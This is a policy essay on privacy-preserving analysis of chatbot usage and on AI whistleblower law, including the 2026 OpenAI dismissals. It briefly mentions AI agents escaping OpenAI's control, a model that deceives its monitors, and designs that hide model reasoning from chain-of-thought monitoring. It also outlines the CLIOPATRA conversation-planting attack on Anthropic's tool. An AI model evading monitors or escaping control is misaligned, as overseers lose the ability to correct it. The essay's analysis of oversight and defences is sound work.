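People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, so privacy is the most serious objection to sharing usage data. Anthropic addresses this with a tool called Anthropic Insights, which *Clio* (2024) introduced under another name. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on. Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and both a model and Anthropic's staff check the descriptions. The researcher receives the descriptions and group sizes but not the conversations. This design resembles the federated data model that the US health department's inspector general suggested for hospitals' safety reports.

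The tool can overstate harm. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and does not allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time. Anthropic warns researchers not to draw conclusions about harm from such questions, and the researchers cannot check the answers because they cannot read the conversations. Anthropic had the groups test their questions first on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but people use WildChat more casually than Claude, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. The company removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced false descriptions.

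It is disputed whether the privacy protection is strong enough. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results. The team linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project but identified no users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a different threat, in which an outsider plants conversations in the data so that the published summary reveals someone else's. They ran a local copy of the tool on invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew only the target's age, gender and one symptom could recover the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases.

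Anthropic replies that such an attack is possible but extremely difficult in practice. It says an attacker would not know what the researchers were asking, or when to plant conversations, because it publishes a sample's dates only afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to be selected at random from a huge amount of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, but they found that the attack succeeded less often in larger samples.

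Anthropic probably has the stronger argument for a voluntary pilot. A legal duty would change that, because a government would presumably ask the same questions on a fixed schedule, and an attacker would then know most of what Anthropic now hides by keeping its timing secret. Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees, which put a mathematical limit on how much any person's data can affect the published result or be revealed by it. A system called Urania already offers them.

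Every protection of this kind makes rare events harder to see. Formal methods usually add random noise, which hardly changes a count of two million but can be larger than a count of three. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum size of its groups substantially after the Imperial audit, which is good for privacy but would almost certainly hide a handful of dangerous answers about warfarin. Privacy-preserving analysis can therefore measure usage, the denominator of an incident rate, much better than it can count incidents, which is one more reason to keep collecting reports from people.

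Asking users to donate their conversations avoids some of these problems. A separate study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), collected complete histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Software removed names and contact details on each volunteer's device before the upload. Researchers could then read real conversations without asking OpenAI. But several years of someone's life events can identify them without a name, so other academics can get only a subset of the data, and they must agree not to try to identify anyone. Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical users, and people with something to hide will rarely volunteer.

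### Trade secrets, misuse and surveillance

Companies have commercial reasons to resist, since rivals could use figures on usage volume by sector and region to decide which customers to pursue. Stein and colleagues partly welcome this because limited publication might encourage competition, but a company that spent years building a market will not. Governments could offer full confidentiality, but Stein and colleagues warn that secret monitoring in other industries has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

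Letting companies report ranges would be a reasonable compromise. If the general chatbot's owner reported 200 to 500 million conversations, its rate would be between 0.08 and 0.2 reports per million. If the medical chatbot's owner reported 10 to 50 million, its rate would be between 0.2 and 1. A regulator could still tell that the medical chatbot's reported rate was at least as high, and competitors would learn little they could not guess.

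Figures on misuse need more care. If a company has to publish how many accounts it closed, it can lower the number by looking for fewer offenders. Published details about misuse can also teach people how to get around safeguards. In its pilot, Anthropic shared most of what the tool found about misuse and withheld only descriptions of how users had evaded its protections. This affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study, and the company told the researchers why it had done so. A regulator could adopt the same rule, but someone outside the company should be able to see what it withholds.

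State surveillance is a different kind of risk, because the government itself might misuse the data. National totals reveal nothing about an individual, but totals by town, week and purpose might, for example if only four people in a small town asked about asylum claims in March. Anthropic's rules for the pilot treat it as a privacy violation to reveal something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as a local religious congregation, and any public scheme should do the same.

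It is safer for governments never to receive conversations in bulk than to rely on legal limits on their use. The usual legal safeguard is to let a statistics office collect the data and to forbid the police and immigration authorities to use it. That works while the law stays the same, but a later government can change it after the data exists. Stein and colleagues accept that chat logs are the most privacy-sensitive item they propose, and want as few people as possible to see personal data.

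### What the law requires

No law in force appears to require AI companies to give governments regular figures on how much, where and for what purposes people use their systems. Three existing approaches come close in different ways.

British law shows how a government could collect such figures. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the Office for National Statistics can compel businesses to answer surveys. Payment companies also voluntarily give it aggregated data. The office could in principle send AI companies a short compulsory questionnaire each quarter, and it has long experience of publishing totals without exposing individual firms. It is less clear how well this would work for a foreign company that keeps its records abroad. Volume thresholds could exempt small firms. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites the European chemicals law, which requires companies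 to register a substance and its uses once they make or import more than a tonne of it a year.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers, rather than statisticians, request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Their work could answer questions that no official thought to ask. But the duty to share data applies only to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It therefore excludes a health app with 50,000 users, and it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot qualifies as a platform or search engine.

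Article 72 of the AI Act is the closest in subject to a duty to share usage data. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it. The provider does not have to send usage totals to an authority regularly, so Stein and colleagues overstate the duty when they describe it as compulsory reporting of metrics. Like the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents, Article 72 depends on the postponed rules on which systems are high-risk, so it probably binds nobody before December 2027.

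Authorities can sometimes obtain figures through an investigation, as when California's Attorney General learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But an investigator gets one company's numbers at one moment and cannot compare them with another company's.

Amending the incident laws would be a cheaper first step than running a new survey. California's law does not require its reporting form to include a question about how much a model is used. Legislators could require each report to state the model version and give a range for the number of conversations that version handled in the previous month. Developers already have this number for models they run themselves, and could ask the host for it when someone else runs the model. A regulator would still not know how many people had asked about blood thinners, but could tell whether 40 reports came from 20 million conversations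 or 400 million.

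## Whistleblower protection and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

Under the reporting laws in Europe and California, the company first judges whether an event meets the definition, and officials may never hear about the events it leaves out. Employees often know about them. A whistleblower, someone who reports wrongdoing or danger from inside an organisation, can tell the authorities about an event that the company judged too minor to report or concealed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, opens with the point that people who work for an organisation are often the first to know about threats to the public.

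Whistleblower laws protect people who report concealment better than people who report a doubtful judgement. A company that hides a reportable incident breaks the law, and most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. But if the company was entitled to decide that an event was not reportable, there may be no breach to report, however dangerous the event was. California officials, for example, put the Hugging Face break-in below their state's reporting threshold. The engineer in the chatbot case has a similar problem, because her employer released an update that did worse on drug interactions, which is alarming but probably not illegal.

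### Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the law offered him little protection.

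In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Other whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has corrected the agreements.

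### The dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams relayed the story and named the researchers as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on why companies should preserve "chain-of-thought" monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Both helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that examined the break-in from outside. Wang had signed the July letter calling for slower AI development.

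The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation that appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Balesni circulated a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had written it. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent it to Greenblatt with OpenAI's permission after removing company secrets. METR had meanwhile hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs of the break-in.

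On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had set their Signal messages with an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI fired all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

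Neither side seems to dispute the phone checks, the use of Signal or Korbak's role as a contact for METR. They disagree about what the researchers did wrong, if anything, and why OpenAI fired them.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | They had put safety first or worked closely with outsiders, and the official reasons were a pretext |
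| Did they leak secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information, and not only in dealings with an outside evaluator | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Was Signal a problem? | OpenAI had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice |
| Why did Wang lose her job? | Her access to an executive's email was not itself the problem | OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly accessing that email; she had asked to lose the access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |
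| Did OpenAI explain itself? | It generally keeps employment matters private | They received no written explanation |

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to let its researchers talk openly with those outside the company. OpenAI said it agreed. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

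The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and the disappearing messages could have supported either side's account. The commentator thezvi, who is broadly sympathetic to the researchers, accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little. Both accounts could also be partly true, because a company can have a sensible rule about approved channels and enforce it more strictly against its critics.

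The dismissals can deter other employees from speaking up, regardless of who is right about them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. If so, OpenAI's managers will also hear less about problems.

### Three laws compared

The table compares California's SB 53, using the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), with the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) and the European Directive. Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative explain the European rules in a guide for potential whistleblowers. They note that countries have put the Directive into national law differently, and some incompletely.

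| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Bill before Congress | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers, shareholders and job applicants |
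| Subject | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's reporting and transparency rules | A breach of federal law related to AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone take advanced AI | A breach of EU law |
| Recipients | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act | The employer, public authorities and, under conditions, the public |
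| Proof | Employee shows that the report contributed to the penalty; employer must then show clearly that it would have acted anyway | Same approach | Employer must show that the penalty had nothing to do with the report |
| Remedy | Court orders, damages and legal fees, and a state fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal fees | Reinstatement and full back pay, with more in some countries |

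All three laws protect whistleblowers who make an honest mistake, provided they had reasonable grounds for their belief. None of them lets an employer override the protection by contract, so an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign could not lawfully stop a protected report.

#### Who is covered

SB 53 protects only a narrow category of employees, which probably includes all three researchers because they worked on safety teams. LawAI warns that a court could limit the category to people who handle catastrophic risks. SB 53 does not protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill. The federal bill would cover all three researchers regardless of their job descriptions. The Directive would cover them only if EU law governed their working relationship with OpenAI, which seems unlikely for staff of a San Francisco company.

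#### What they reported

The researchers mainly worried that new designs would make AI systems harder to understand and control. SB 53 would protect them for warning of danger only if they had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's activities posed a specific danger from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They could argue that a model whose reasoning nobody can read is more likely to escape its developer's control, which is one of the routes to catastrophe that the law lists. But a design under discussion falls well short of a specific danger. Balesni had said publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, but that statement is more about AI in general than about a particular activity at OpenAI.

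LawAI objects that hardly anyone can calculate whether a new kind of risk would kill 50 people or 49. The federal bill has no such threshold, but it requires the employee to reasonably believe that somebody failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. OpenAI could argue that its published research on monitoring models and its agreement with the researchers' letter were an appropriate response.

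Under the Directive, the researchers would have had to link their concern to a breach of EU law. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that one of the most capable models has inadequate cybersecurity, which the AI Act prohibits. A model design that a company has not adopted does not breach EU law. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model.

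#### Whom they told, and what they could prove

The researchers' best claim would be based on what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni says he took the August proposal to a senior executive, and Korbak says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. SB 53 and the federal bill both protect reports to a manager or to a colleague with the authority to act, if the subject of the report qualifies.

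If a court accepted that Balesni's warning qualified for protection and contributed to his dismissal, SB 53 would require OpenAI to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. OpenAI could no longer rely on a general reference to a breach of trust and would have to produce the evidence from its investigation. If it had solid proof of a serious leak, it could win even if his managers also disliked his views.

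A California court could order temporary relief during the case, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. The court cannot protect an employee from dismissal for unrelated misconduct. The state fine is negligible for a large company, so most of the financial deterrent comes from the employee's lawsuit.

SB 53 works better against concealment. Suppose an OpenAI employee learns that a model deceived the company's monitors in a way that meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and has good reason to think OpenAI missed the reporting deadline. She can tell the Attorney General, and California's general whistleblower law protects her even if her job has nothing to do with safety. The state keeps incident reports confidential, so she might not know whether OpenAI has filed one. LawAI suggests this gives companies a reason to tell their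 staff what they have reported.

The engineer who knew about the chatbot's weakness would probably have the least protection under SB 53, which doesn't cover the man's injury. The federal bill fits her case well, since she could reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond to a specific danger to public health. In Europe she might rely on product safety or consumer protection law, both of which the Directive already covered before August.

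### Telling an outside evaluator

None of the three laws lists non-profit evaluators among those an employee can safely report to. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI had not authorised, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the disclosure, however important it was for safety. His answer to OpenAI is that talking to METR was his job. That is a good defence if he stayed within his instructions, but it does not rely on whistleblower law.

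The researchers would have been safer if they had taken evidence of a legal breach to California's Attorney General, who was investigating the break-in. This is odd because METR's specialists might understand a new model design much better than a state lawyer would. Legislators had a reason for the limit, since public officials have legal duties and can act on what they learn, while anyone can set up a non-profit and call it an evaluator. A sensible compromise would protect disclosures to government-approved evaluators that accept binding confidentiality rules.

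The Directive is slightly more flexible. It protects people who go public if the employer or the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. It also protects them if they have good reason to expect that an authority would collude with the wrongdoer, or that they would face retaliation for reporting to it. Koivula and Koch describe public disclosure broadly, as sharing information outside the official channels. On that reading, a worker under an EU contract might be able to go to METR as a last resort. A METR employee who helped the worker make a report could count as a "facilitator" and receive protection, although METR itself could not.

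Evaluators can be whistleblowers too, but American law gives them little protection. If a METR researcher reported that a developer had published only its favourable test results, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her from the developer, because she works for METR. The developer could end her access, and Sayidali and colleagues note that companies can already cut off outside testers through their terms of service. In October METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from its work inside the company, so an evaluator may need a developer's permission to publish findings as well as to get access.

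### How to strengthen the federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, published proposed amendments in July with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research group. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill and want Congress to pass it, preferably with changes. They would:

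- remove the words about failing to respond appropriately, so that reporting the danger is enough
- cover breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53
- cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including evaluators' staff
- protect employees who go public when other channels fail, when reporting through them would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent
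- forbid agreements that discourage protected reports, even if the company never enforces them
- presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report
- count equity as part of back pay, and stop employers from using a worker's visa as a threat
- fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime

The first change would have helped the OpenAI researchers most, because it would have removed the company's easiest defence. The 90-day presumption might also have helped, since OpenAI fired them within about two months of the August proposal. The company could still have rebutted the presumption with evidence of misconduct. California already has a similar presumption in a separate law, SB 497.

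Equity matters because it makes up so much of the pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for an Anthropic engineer, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Double back pay without the equity would roughly replace what the engineer had lost, leaving little or no deterrent. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53 treats as large, the proposed fine could reach $5 million, 500 times California's maximum.

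The ban on agreements that discourage reporting follows an SEC rule. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by Congress's audit office that broad non-disclosure agreements silence employees even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. The SEC can penalize a company for imposing such an agreement even if no one has broken it. One of its penalties in the 2024 financial year was $18 million.

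The amendments would still not make METR a protected recipient. They would protect METR researchers who reported on OpenAI to the government and OpenAI employees who lawfully helped them do so. An OpenAI employee who simply told METR about a secret design would have to rely on the proposed rule for public disclosures.

Luskin also proposes that whistleblower protection cover an employer's failure to follow its own safety procedures. SB 53 partly does this by letting staff report that one of the largest developers is not complying with its published safety framework. But it may not cover promises made outside that framework, which might include OpenAI's September promise to bring in outside assessors.

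In June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

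### Channels inside and outside the company

SB 53 requires the largest developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must tell the employee each month what it has done about the report. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. This would have given OpenAI's board a second way to learn of concerns like Balesni's.

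LawAI points out a gap in SB 53's protection. An employee may use the internal channel on the basis of a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is a higher standard. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and not be protected by SB 53. Anonymity may also be hard to keep in practice. OpenAI's investigators were looking for a leak when they asked to see personal phones, and a similar search, which SB 53 does not prohibit, could easily uncover a lawful report to the Attorney General.

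In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an external reporting channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It accepts anonymous reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to the developer of a general-purpose model, or of another AI system the Office supervises. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is. Since August the Office has also been able to act on the reports it receives.

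An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could apparently use this channel. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative warns that European protection from retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law, so the employee would have to rely mostly on anonymity. Koivula and Koch, writing before August, expected even workers in Europe to be best protected if they reported to a national authority, which could pass the case on.

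Companies could remove some of the uncertainty themselves. The Initiative is campaigning for them to publish their whistleblowing policies, because SB 53 requires them to tell employees about their legal rights but does not require them to show the public how internal complaints work. In their letter, the dismissed researchers similarly asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Without such a statement, a cautious employee may avoid those groups altogether.

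Anthropic went further in October, when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories. Employees can follow that rule without guessing what they may share, but the exceptions include model architectures, the subject that worried the OpenAI researchers most.

### Trade secrets, national security and mistakes

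Anthropic's exception is also some evidence that OpenAI's concern about secrecy was genuine. Both companies treat the design of their models as one of their most valuable secrets, and a rival could copy an idea from a short description. Non-profit evaluators also hire from a small pool of specialists who talk to people at several companies, and METR has since hired Greenblatt.

The laws deal with this mainly by limiting who may receive the secret. The California Legislature's *SB 53* protects reports to authorities but not to journalists, and it exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. The Directive lets a whistleblower reveal a trade secret only if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. This seems a fair balance for reports to governments. A company could tell evaluators the safety-relevant fact without revealing the technique behind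 it. For example, METR needs to know whether a new model hides more of its reasoning, but probably not how the engineers achieved it.

National security raises similar concerns with higher stakes, because a report about weak security can help a thief. The federal bill would let employees take such a report to any member of Congress, but it sets no rules for handling sensitive details. Congress could reasonably add safeguards, such as a secure office to receive them. The Directive excludes some defence matters, and Gitau and colleagues would not protect people who make classified information public. But secrecy can also endanger security. If a company guards its model weights badly and will not fix the problem, an employee who tells the government may prevent a theft.

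Mistaken reports are inevitable, because most employees see only part of what their company knows. An engineer might report that managers ignored a failed test, not knowing that another team had already fixed the fault. Her mistake does little harm if she tells an authority that checks the facts in confidence, but much more if she accuses the company in public. This is a good reason to treat publicity as a last resort. It is a weaker reason for a threshold of 50 casualties, which would also stop many accurate reports from reaching officials.

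Employees can also check their concerns before they report anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The experts could tell the engineer whether a drop in a drug-interaction score was serious or within the normal range.

### How a disclosure could enter an incident record

The engineer's warning belongs in the record of the man's stomach bleeding because it shows that the developer could have known about the weakness before anyone was hurt. But copying her message into a shared database could expose her even if her name is removed. If five people saw the test result and only she objected to the release, "an engineer objected" identifies her to the other four.

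It would be safer for the authority to treat her message as a lead and base the record on other evidence. Suppose she writes to the AI Office through its anonymous inbox, and the developer has separately reported the man's injury. The injury report would give the Office sufficient reason to ask for every medical test of every model update in the past year, not just the test she mentioned. The developer would have to collect more documents, but it could not tell from the request which ones interested the Office or whether anyone had tipped it off.

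| Information | Where it should go |
|---|---|
| The engineer's message and her answers to follow-up questions | A restricted file at the AI Office |
| Test results that the developer hands over | The investigation file |
| The fact that a test showed the weakness before release | The shared incident record, with the developer's documents as the source |
| The engineer's objection | The shared record only if the company's own papers mention it and do not point to her |

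The shared record would have the same incident number as the reports from the hospital and the app firm, but would not link to the restricted file. The AI Incident Database could add the finding once the Office had published it. NASA cannot contact its aviation reporters again after it returns their names, but the engineer could use the AI Office's inbox to tell officials if the developer had left out the important test.

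In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and employees' concerns go to the Attorney General, and LawAI wants the two offices to work closely together. The Attorney General's staff could pass on a fact for an incident record once they had confirmed it through another source, without sharing the employee's report.

Sometimes there will be no other evidence, because the company kept no record or destroyed it. The authority could then enter the claim as unconfirmed, worded so that it could have come from anyone on a large team, or wait for a second witness. A support service called Psst already lets people store an encrypted description of a concern and choose to be contacted only if someone else raises a similar one. If the engineer and a colleague had both done this, they could report together, and neither would be the only possible source.
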